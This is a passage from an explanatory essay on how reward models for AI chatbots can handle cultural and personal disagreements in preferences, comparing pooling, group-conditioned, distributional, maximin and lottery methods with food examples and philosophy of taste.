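The test is easier than predicting a taste from a country's name, because the contexts state fairly directly what matters. Models also sometimes failed to follow the context. When the instructions called for bad answers, GPT-4 Turbo still scored the normally preferred response higher in 39% of comparisons from one dataset.

Pitis and colleagues also split a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If c is the true context and g is the model's guess, then

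|Δ(c) − Δ̂(g)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(g)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it is given the correct context, and the second is the error added by guessing the wrong one. In the two-group example, the high-overlap dish scores 1.99 above the other for group A and 1.99 below it for group B. A model that had learned both groups' preferences perfectly would have a first term of zero, but if it mistook one group for the other, its predicted score difference would be off by 3.98.

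### Separate rewards for separate groups

The most direct method is Bradley's remedy of fitting each group separately, but small groups rarely supply enough judgments to train a reward model from nothing. Oh and colleagues instead adapt an existing general reward model to each country. Their method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), has four steps:

1. Take the comparisons made by people from one country, and score both responses in each with the general model.
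2. Discard the comparisons where the general model already gives the person's choice a probability above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Give each remaining comparison the weight W = min(1, exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / T)), where r is the general model's score and T is a setting close to 1.
4. Continue training the general model on the weighted comparisons, which produces a reward model for that country.

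The weight shrinks as the general model scores the response the person rejected further above the one they chose. With T at 1, the weight is 0.37 for a gap of one point and 0.02 for a gap of four. Oh and colleagues reason that small gaps are more likely to reflect culture, while large ones are more likely to reflect mistakes or extreme opinions.

That assumption is doubtful, because if two cultures really want opposite things, the largest disagreements are the most informative. The general model can also be wrong. In one published example, a Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese, and preferred a reply that answered the question over one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The general model scored the second reply 6.25 points higher, so the Canadian's sensible judgment would get a weight of about 0.002.

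The table gives average results for the seven countries. The middle column shows how often the adapted model matched the person's preference, counting only the comparisons where the general OpenAssistant model did not.

| Further training on a country's judgments | OpenAssistant accuracy | Sides with the person in disagreements | Tülu 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
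| Discarding only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Discarding and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points over ordinary training (the "equal weights" row). Mexico's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%, but that is only about eight of its 122 comparisons. The average gain for OpenAssistant was 1.3 points after tuning, but part of it may be luck because the settings were chosen for their results on the same test comparisons. For Tülu 3, the best version gained less than 0.2 points.

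Discarding comparisons without weighting the rest gave very poor results, because a model trained only on cases where people contradicted the general model learns to contradict it everywhere, including where everyone agrees. With weighting, choosing which comparisons to discard did help. In one test, OpenAssistant reached 63.7%, compared with 60.3% when the researchers discarded the same number at random.

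The country models stayed close to the general model even after tuning. When a person disagreed with the general model, the tuned models matched the person's judgment only 29% of the time. Oh and colleagues don't regard a higher figure as always better, because some of those judgments are errors.

Another test compared the models' scores with national answers to opinion surveys in four countries where SCPO had already beaten ordinary training on PRISM. A measure of similarity rose from 83 to 90 out of 100. It would be more revealing to test each country's model on the other countries' judgments. If the Mexican model predicted Chileans' judgments as well as the Chilean model did, the models would have learned general lessons about chatbot answers and little about national taste.

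### Personal rewards built from shared parts

People within a country disagree a great deal, so a reward for each person would be better still, but nobody makes enough comparisons to train one. A common solution is to learn a few components from everyone's data and give each person their own weights:

r(y, person) = k₁ × r₁(y) + k₂ × r₂(y) + …

If one component measures richness and another measures heat, a diner's choice between two soups can help estimate the weight they give each component, and so help predict their choice between two stews.

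Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract components of preference from pooled comparisons. A language model represents each response as a list of a few thousand numbers. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a component. To adapt to a new user, they test every component on a few of the user's comparisons and give more weight to the components that predict the user's choices well.

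Luo and colleagues applied this method to 550,000 comparisons. With a small base model, one component picked the more humorous response 96% of the time, against 69% for an ordinary reward model. They chose the best of 100 components for each quality, which inflates the result. But with about 80 examples per quality, the best of 100 random guessers would typically reach only about 64%, so the component did capture something about humor. With a larger base model, the gap narrowed to 95% against 89%. They also report that their adapted rewards outperform a single score and earlier methods that combine several rewards.

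The components describe how the responses in the data differ, which may not be how people differ. If everyone likes clear writing, clarity could be a large component without helping to tell users apart. A taste that matters only to a small culture might barely influence the main components. Oh et al. raise a related objection to two other personalization methods: PAL, which treats each user as a mixture of typical users, and VPL, which infers a hidden description of each user. Researchers have mostly tested them on artificial preferences or preferences about images and reported averages over users, so a good average could hide a group that the method serves badly.

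Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that needs no labels. It fits a small set of rewards so that the share of rewards ranking one response above another matches the share of people who do. In the earlier four-dish example, 55% of people rank the dishes H, M, D, L and 45% rank them L, M, D, H. Two rewards with those rankings, weighted 55% and 45%, reproduce the percentages for all six pairs of dishes.

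A very different population produces the same pooled percentages. In it, 45% of people rank the dishes H, L, M, D, another 45% rank them M, D, L, H, and 10% rank them H, M, D, L. L is the favourite of 45% of people in the first population but of nobody in the second. The pooled percentages therefore can't show whether anyone would order L, which is another reason to record which comparisons came from the same person.

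### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which also works with anonymous comparisons. The reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that something not recorded in the data, such as the judge's culture, affects how people value the response.

One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and trains on the loss

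−log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn at random for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

The version with fixed levels suits the four dishes. H scores 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, L scores 3 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, M always scores 2, and D always scores 1. If we draw each dish's score independently and count ties as half a win, these spreads reproduce all six percentages exactly, which a single score for each dish couldn't do.

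The spreads don't show that the people who give H a low score are the same people who give L a high one. The model treats the scores as independent, so it can't determine who should get which dish. The numbers also don't measure how much people care, because this version's loss depends only on which score is higher. The model would fit equally well with 100 in place of 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with

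r² = variance of average scores / (variance of average scores + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means the response alone determines its score. For the four dishes, r² is 0.136/(0.136 + 1.114), or 0.11, so about 89% of the variation depends on who is judging.

They tested this on conversations that people had judged either for helpfulness or for harmlessness. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments, and 0.53 for the two together. The method detected that the combined data contained two standards, without labels showing which standard each judgment used. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data, so the values are useful for comparing datasets but don't directly measure disagreement. They also reflect judges' random errors.

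Developers can use the spread of scores cautiously by choosing the response with the best low-end score instead of the best average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The model with fixed score levels did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, and 13% when it used the bottom 1% of each spread. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The hidden context in this test was the standard that judges had to apply, and disagreement between cultures may be harder to detect than that.

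### Raising the lowest group's reward

If everyone must get the same policy, developers can choose the one that is best for whichever group it serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It needs a reward r_g for each group g and looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over g of (average r_g under π)]

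The training algorithm has to repeatedly identify the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and update the policy in that group's favour. This produces a single policy, so the system doesn't need information about who is asking, but developers need to know the groups during training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, point out that the method requires curated data for each community.

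Comparing rewards between groups raises a problem that pooling hides, because adding 10 to every score in one group changes none of its Bradley–Terry predictions but can change which group counts as worst off. If the four dishes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to each person in order of rank, maximin chooses M, which gives everyone 2. Adding 10 to the minority's scores makes the majority the worst-off group whichever dish is chosen, so maximin chooses H. Developers can instead measure each group's gain over the original system, but the result then depends on how well that system already served each group.

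The rule also ignores group size. It would still select M if the minority were 1% of diners, although H would then give an average of 2.97 and M only 2.

Oh and colleagues mention a related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which minimises the largest prediction loss in any group. It protects groups whose choices the model predicts badly. These can include a group whose judges answered carelessly, and giving that group more weight in training would not make its answers predictable.

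### Lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery assigns each dish a probability of being chosen, such that no other lottery would beat it in a vote. The margin of dish y over dish z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z, and a lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is zero or more. This method doesn't need groups or scores.

When one dish beats each of the others, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. When the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes dishes. Suppose 40% of people rank three dishes stew, gratin, salad, 35% rank them gratin, salad, stew, and 25% rank them salad, stew, gratin. Stew then beats gratin by 30 percentage points, gratin beats salad by 50, and salad beats stew by 20. The maximal lottery gives stew a probability of 50%, salad 30% and gratin 20%. Its average margin against each dish is zero. Against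 stew, for example, it is 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.

These probabilities differ from the shares of people who like each dish best. Gratin is the favourite of 35% of people, more than salad, but is drawn less often in the lottery. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit would rank gratin first, because its large win over salad gives it the highest Borda score. The lottery gives it the lowest probability because stew, the most common opponent, beats it.

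Nash learning from human feedback, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, applies this idea to language models. Developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. Unlike a single score, this model can represent cyclic preferences. Training then compares the language model's responses with those from versions of itself and favours the preferred ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the ideal result is the maximal lottery over all possible texts up to a given length. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues explain, developers also penalise drift from the original language model.

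Most of the evidence for the method is theoretical. Maximal lotteries have low worst-case distortion, and adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the chance of getting that answer. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

The lottery's larger weakness for cultural disagreement is that it drops minority preferences whenever one response beats each of the others by majority vote. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, that response gets all the probability, before any penalty for drift. The preference model may have recorded the preferences of the other 49% accurately, but the objective doesn't reward the policy for reflecting them.

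### The four dishes under each rule

The table applies these rules to the four dishes, with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in order of rank.

| Rule | Dish served | Value to the 55% | Value to the 45% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry score | M | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best bottom 10% of the spread | M | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximin | M | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximal lottery | H | 3 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Random choice of H (55%) or L (45%) | H or L | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.52 |
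| Group-conditioned reward | H to the 55%, L to the 45% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three rules choose M, but for different reasons. The pooled score chooses it because M has the best average position, and would switch to H if the majority grew beyond two-thirds. The bottom-10% rule would switch once the minority fell below 10% of diners. The groups' sizes don't affect maximin's choice, but it would stop choosing M if M were worth only 1 to everyone, because serving H half the time and L half the time would give each group a higher average of 1.5.

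The maximal lottery picks H because H wins every vote by 55% to 45%. It doesn't take into account that the 45% rank H last, or that everyone finds M acceptable.

The random choice reflects the population's range of tastes, since each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size. But it leaves both groups worse off on average than M does, because people often get the dish they like least. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from several policies keeps a system's output varied, which is useful in creative work.

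Only the group-conditioned reward gives everyone their favourite, because the other rules have to choose one policy for everybody. Whether a system should treat groups differently is a separate question, but even if it should, this advantage depends on knowing which group the person ordering belongs to.

### How the system learns the context

Suppose the system can only estimate the probability p that a diner has the majority's tastes. The expected values are 3p for H, 2 for M and 3(1 − p) for L. The best choice is H if p is above two-thirds, L if it is below one-third, and M in between. If the system knows nothing about a diner, p is 0.55 and the diner should get M. A system that keeps the two sets of preferences separate should therefore still compromise, but only when it is unsure which set a diner has.

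A label such as country must therefore predict tastes well to change which dish is best. If 60% of people in one country have the majority's tastes and 40% in another do, knowing a diner's country leaves p at 0.6 or 0.4, and M is still the best dish for everyone. Seeing the diner make one choice would be more useful. If people choose their preferred dish 88% of the time, a diner who picks H over L once raises p from 0.55 to 0.90.

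The simplest way to get this information is to ask. A restaurant can put both H and L on the menu, and a chatbot can offer two different answers or ask what the user has in mind. But users won't answer a questionnaire before every request, so systems also have to infer the context.

Caprioli and colleagues show how well this can work with plenty of data. They took 45,661 recipes from 23 cuisines and sorted the ingredients into 20 types, such as dairy, spices and fish. For each cuisine, they built a network from counts of how often each pair of types occurs together. A strudel with apples, raisins, butter and puff pastry, for example, adds two fruit–dairy pairs, two fruit–bakery pairs, one fruit–fruit pair and one dairy–bakery pair.

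The researchers trained a program to identify cuisines from networks built from samples of 75 recipes. They tested it on one network built from the 15% of each cuisine's recipes that they had set aside. It identified the cuisine correctly 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. With only the frequencies of the ingredient types, it was right 79% of the time and confused Korean with Japanese and Greek with Italian, so combinations carry information about a cuisine that ingredient frequencies don't. When the researchers removed about 90% of the links from each network, accuracy was still 87%.

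These results concern large sets of recipes. The test sets ranged from about 21 recipes for the Portuguese group to about 2,400 for the American one. The Portuguese group was the only one the full networks still confused. A single user, by contrast, may have asked a chatbot for three recipes, one of them for a guest. In the earlier example, small differences between two countries gave a 92% chance of guessing someone's country correctly from 50 yes-or-no questions, but the chance would be 68% with only 5 questions.

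Caprioli and colleagues' program identifies a tradition, but a reward model has to predict a person's choice, and someone who cooks Korean food may not be Korean or want a Korean answer to a question about their mother. Pitis and colleagues tried to infer tastes more directly, from a user's own comparisons. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo judge pairs of responses as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a new profile from a few of those judgments, and a reward model used it to predict the remaining judgments.

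| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 64% |
| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 70% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76% |
| True profile | 80% |

Two comparisons helped considerably, mostly for users whose tastes differed from the model's default assumptions. For one such user, accuracy rose from 31% to 56% after two comparisons and to 76% after 32. But the same language model both simulated the users and inferred their profiles, and simulated users are probably more consistent than real ones. A person who wants brief answers at work and long ones at home would be harder to describe in one profile.

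### Wrong labels, mixed backgrounds and scarce data

Errors in the labels do harm when a system is in use, because a diner served the other group's dish gets 0 instead of the 2 they would have got from M. If the system treats every label as certain, serving M to everyone is better only when more than a third of diners are mislabeled.

During training, wrong group labels make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 20% of the judgments labelled as group B's in the two-group example really came from group A. The high-overlap dish's share of those judgments rises from 12% to 27%, and its fitted gap in group B shrinks from −1.99 to −0.98. A developer might then conclude that the groups hardly disagree.

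Some people don't fit a single label. A woman who was born in Mexico to Korean parents and lives in Canada could belong to three of a system's groups, and her tastes may not match the average of any of them. Giving the model all three facts is better than choosing one, but few people in the data will share that combination. Wu and Bodhwani warn that averaging overlapping groups by size would count some people more than once. Giving each person their own weights on shared components avoids the problem, because no one has to belong to a group.

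Finer groups also have fewer judgments each. If PRISM's 1,500 participants were spread evenly over its 75 countries, there would be 20 per country. Dividing them by gender and three age bands would leave about three in each group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average. A simple version is

estimate = (n × group's share + m × overall share) / (n + m)

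where n is the number of judgments from the group and m sets how much the overall average counts. If 8 of a group's 10 judgments favour L, the overall share is 45% and m is 20, the estimate is 57%. As more judgments arrive, the group's own share dominates. Starting each country's model from a general one, as Oh and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Partial pooling reduces errors due to chance, but it also makes an unusual culture look more ordinary until its members have supplied enough data.

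Another response to scarce data is to simulate the missing people. Wu and colleagues use public statistics to divide a country into demographic groups, then have a language model write several possible viewpoints for each group and answer survey questions from those viewpoints. In tests on 28,763 combinations of country and question, the distance between predicted and actual answers was 13% to 25% smaller than with an earlier method that used one model per broad community.

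The method needs no survey answers for training, which makes it attractive for countries that have none. But it worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when groups were weighted by their estimated share of the population. If the simulated groups and their estimated sizes were accurate, population weights would be correct by definition. The result suggests that some of the groups' opinions or sizes were wrong, and it would be risky to train a reward model on the simulated opinions as if they were real judgments.

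A system can also exaggerate what a correct label means. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the system's answers, both with and without the label, to real answers from the same group. Suppose 40% of a group favour a dish and the system's default estimate is 60%. If the label moves the estimate to 10%, the system has moved in the right direction but is now wrong by 30 percentage points instead of 20. They also recommend including questions on which the groups agree, because a system that changes its answers to those questions has invented a cultural difference.

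## When one shared objective is defensible

Developers may sometimes do better with one objective for everybody, because keeping preferences separate by culture has its own risks, such as finding cultural differences that don't exist. There are several arguments for pooling preferences, each with a reasonable reply.

### Preferences that people share

A single score does little harm where people agree, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it has worked well on tasks where judges mostly agree. Cultures ranked smells in similar orders, and they seem to rank values similarly too. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three sets of surveys about what people consider important, one of students and teachers in 67 countries and two of representative samples from 19 and 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries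 about which values matter most.

But people can agree about values in general and still disagree about particular cases. The philosopher David Hume noticed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, because the words express praise and blame. The agreement disappears once critics turn to particular works. He thought the same was partly true of morals. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both praise prudence, but Homer's prudent hero, Ulysses, lies even when he has no need to, while Fénelon's hero would rather face great danger than tell a lie.

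People everywhere may want a chatbot to be respectful but disagree about whether a blunt correction is respectful. Evidence for a shared objective therefore has to come from people's judgments of actual responses, including ones they might disagree about.

### Groups too small for their own model

A reward model trained on very few judgments will be inaccurate, even if those judgments represent a group faithfully. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, measured this with 34 people who had each compared at least 100 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They tried ordinary pooling and federated learning, in which each person's device trains a copy of the model on that person's judgments and a server repeatedly averages the copies. The table shows how often the final models, trained from three language models of increasing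 size, predicted a person's choice.

| Training | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgments only | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| Pooled judgments, then personal training | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| Averaged copies, then personal training | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Averaged copies with balanced groups, then personal training | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

Training on one person's judgments alone did worst with the two smaller models. With the largest model, it slightly beat ordinary pooling, so scarce data may become a weaker reason to pool as language models improve. Personal training added less than 4 points to any of the shared models, which suggests that most of what the models could learn about these people applied to all of them. Each figure comes from about 1,700 test comparisons, so gaps of one or two points could be due to chance.

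A shared model can be a good starting point even when people want opposite things. Kim and colleagues simulated 40 people in four equal groups, who preferred either elementary or PhD-level explanations, and either humorous or serious ones. The shared model, an average across everyone, was right only 50% of the time because the opposite preferences cancelled out. After ten short training steps on each person's judgments, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 91% when training started from a separate model for each group. The shared model had already learned from everyone's data to recognise humour and difficulty, so each person's judgments were needed only to learn that person's preferences.

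This worked less well when the groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 members. The shared model was biased towards the larger groups, and its accuracy after ten steps was only 62%. Drawing people more evenly from the four groups raised accuracy to 92%, and doubling the length of the shared training without balancing the groups raised it to 91%. *PAFO* (2026) also assumes that a model trained on mixed data mainly reflects the majority, and continues training it on the minority's judgments. A shortage of data is therefore a good reason to share most of the training, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the same final score.

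### Labels that become stereotypes

If most variation is between individuals, a system that adapts to a user's country will often guess wrong. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studied this using situations where a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a guest at a meal in India would like to start while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. Language models chose the custom more often when the situation was set in Asia or the Middle East than in a Western or Latin American country.

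Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. People agreed least about situations in their own country. The researchers suggest that familiar norms seem more negotiable. People may also defer more readily to customs they don't know well. Either way, outsiders' agreement about a country's customs is a poor guide to how much its residents agree.

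Three of the six models chose the custom more often than the participants did, and one chose the personal preference more often. Giving the models a participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably bring their choices closer to the participants'. The average gap between the model's and the participants' rates of choosing the personal preference fell from 19 to 15 percentage points for one model but rose from 9 to 13 for another.

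Without the labels, though, a pooled score still treats every user like the average judge. Labels can also be informative. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for several countries on their survey-based data, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values than other models' answers. But the evaluators were choosing the answer more typical of their country, not the one they would want themselves, so a stereotyped answer could do well. A user's request and earlier choices are usually better evidence of what they want than their nationality, so developers can avoid stereotypes without using the same score for everyone.

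### Decisions that bind everyone

Ana and Ben can order different dinners, but they have to agree on a dish if they are planning a wedding with one main course. Developers likewise need a default answer for users they know nothing about, and common rules for dangerous requests. Wu and Bodhwani, who generally favour preserving disagreement, accept that combining preferences is useful when a system must choose one action.

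However, needing one answer doesn't determine how to choose it. The pooled score and the maximal lottery led to different dishes for the same diners. Wu and Bodhwani point out that protecting minorities, matching the population and helping the worst-off group can each justify different weights. Even equal weighting depends on how someone counts the viewpoints. If a researcher splits one of three viewpoints into two similar versions, its share of the weight rises from a third to a half. Developers who keep the groups' judgments separate until the last step can at least see how their rule affects each group.

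Some decisions also bind people without requiring a chatbot to take a side. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The city has to adopt one policy, but a chatbot asked about it can describe residents' main views.

### A standard set by good judges

Developers also have to decide whose judgments to collect. Hume thought beauty was a feeling in the observer, not a quality of the object, but he denied that everyone's feelings were equally good guides. He argued that some qualities naturally please people, and that inexperience or prejudice can keep a person from responding to them, just as someone with a fever can't judge flavours.

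In his essay on taste, David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The men disagreed with everyone else, and partly with each other, because each had noticed something real.

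Hume says that good judges have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised and made comparisons, and are free from prejudice. He calls their joint verdict "the true standard of taste and beauty". Whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, so people can argue about it with evidence. If Hume is right, a developer should prefer a small panel of qualified judges to a large random sample, and should not let careless or inexperienced judges outvote them.

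Hume considered two sources of variation in taste blameless: differences in temperament, and the customs of a person's age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can show that one of these preferences is right. He therefore excludes many cultural differences from his single standard, so his view doesn't imply that a panel of judges should average away every disagreement. He also expects a critic judging a work made for another country to adopt its audience's point of view, which he thinks most people can't do. A developer who follows him would need judges who know the users' culture well.

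The main danger is that people in power will mistake their own customs for good judgment. Hume himself wrote that the crudest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration. A developer could make the same mistake by choosing new judges because they agree with its existing ones. Expertise may also be less useful for food than for literature. Hume admits that a very delicate palate can inconvenience its owner and their friends, and an expert who detects a trace of iron in a wine may not know what most diners would enjoy.

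The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that Hume's old-fashioned vocabulary invites conflicting readings, and that "Of the Standard of Taste" doesn't represent his whole theory. But Hume clearly states the exception for blameless differences in that essay.

### Disagreement without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel defends the common intuition that two people can disagree about taste without either being wrong. A simple argument seems to rule this out. Suppose Ana believes the gratin is tastier than the beef, and Ben believes it isn't. If it is tastier, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

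One response is to say that Ana only means "I prefer the gratin" and Ben only means "I don't". Both can then be right, but they no longer disagree. Kölbel also objects that this erases a useful distinction between a verdict and a preference. If Ana tries both dishes again and changes her mind, she can say that her old verdict was false, although it was true that she preferred the gratin at the time.

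His own solution is that the same claim can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's. A belief is then mistaken if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. Opinions can still be wrong. If two people disagree about how many chairs are in a room, at least one is wrong. People can also be wrong about matters of taste, for example if they have forgotten what one of the things they are comparing is like.

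Although Kölbel was not writing about reward models, his view fits a score that depends on both the judge and the dish. It suggests collecting judgments from the people who will receive the model's answers, provided they have properly considered the alternatives. Averaging repeated judgments from one person, or judgments from people who share a perspective, can reduce error, but an average of Ana's and Ben's judgments would not describe either person's taste.

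*Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change their view, and counts this against relativism because other disagreements sometimes do. If two careful people count 24 and 26 chairs, for example, each has some reason to move towards 25, but Ana has no such reason to move towards Ben's opinion of the gratin. Averaging their scores may be a fair compromise, but it doesn't give a more accurate estimate of how good the dish is.

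Developers don't need to accept relativism to reach this conclusion. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that faultless disagreement about matters of taste is compatible with realism. Hume and Kölbel both give reasons not to average across blameless cultural differences. They differ more over untrained judges. Hume would give little weight to a diner with no experience of a cuisine, while Kölbel could accept that diner's considered opinion as correct from their own perspective.

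### Where the comparison with food fails

A restaurant can offer two menus, and a diner who gets the wrong dish usually loses only an enjoyable dinner. An AI system's answers can matter more, and they often mix taste with fact. If someone asks how to cook chicken for guests, whether to use butter or ginger is a matter of taste, but whether the cooking time makes the meat safe is a matter of fact. A judge who picks one of two answers gives a single verdict on taste and safety together.

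Pooling judgments works much better for questions of fact than for questions of taste. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of recognising the correct cooking time, a majority of 11 judges will be right 92% of the time. If 70% of people prefer butter to ginger, asking more people only measures that share more precisely, and the other 30% still prefer ginger. But pooling also strengthens common misconceptions. If each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of 11 will be right 8% of the time. Factual questions therefore need fact-checking or knowledgeable judges as well as more votes.

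Judges' reasons can help separate error from taste. In the Community Alignment data from Zhang and colleagues, 44% of the choices include a written explanation. A choice based on a false belief about chicken needs to be treated differently from one based on an answer's tone.

Developers also need to avoid letting an appealing style make up for unsafe advice. If accuracy adds 2 points to an answer's score and charm adds 3 for a particular group, a charming answer with an unsafe cooking time will score higher than an accurate but dull one. It would be better to require every answer to pass the same accuracy and safety check, and then use each group's preferences to choose among those that pass.

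An answer that its user likes may also have consequences for other people. Borah and colleagues describe a user who values honesty and asks whether to correct a coworker in public, although local norms favour indirect feedback. They also cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence. Users' approval alone can't measure such effects on others, whether or not developers pool it.

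Moral disagreements are harder to classify. Hume would excuse unfamiliar, innocent customs in old poems, such as princesses fetching water, but not cruelty that the poet fails to condemn. Kölbel lists moral value among the topics where disagreement might be faultless, though he thinks the intuition is strongest for taste. Even if two opposing moral views are faultless, a coworker has to live with whichever one the user acts on. This effect on someone else can justify a common rule where a difference in taste would not.

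### Four questions to ask in order

Developers can use the following questions to decide whether a particular disagreement calls for more than one set of preferences.

1. **Is the disagreement stable?** Ask the same people again. If their choices change at random, pooling will reduce the noise. If they stay the same, check whether they rest on a factual mistake, because people can repeat mistakes consistently. A difference between groups should also survive a change in method, unlike the pairing results for Italy and India.

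2. **Does it reverse the ranking?** If 88% of one group and 60% of another prefer the same answer, one score can rank that answer first for both. If the second figure is 30%, it can't. Developers should look within groups as well, because the 60% still leaves many people who prefer the other answer.

3. **Does it follow a context that the system can know?** This might be something in the request, the user's earlier choices or their reply to a question. Where it is, a group-conditioned or personal reward can use it. Otherwise the system needs a default that works reasonably well for both sides, or it can offer two answers.

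4. **Can people receive different answers?** They usually can if the difference concerns style or taste. They may not be able to if it concerns a fact, a danger to others or a decision that a group must make together. Developers then need one answer and should state the rule they used to choose it.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. Each person's preference is probably stable, and the two groups would rank the replies in opposite orders. The message doesn't show which reply the user would want, and their country would be weak evidence. But giving two grieving people different replies harms nobody else. The system should therefore learn both preferences, begin with a reply that would comfort either person, and draw on faith once the user mentions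 it.
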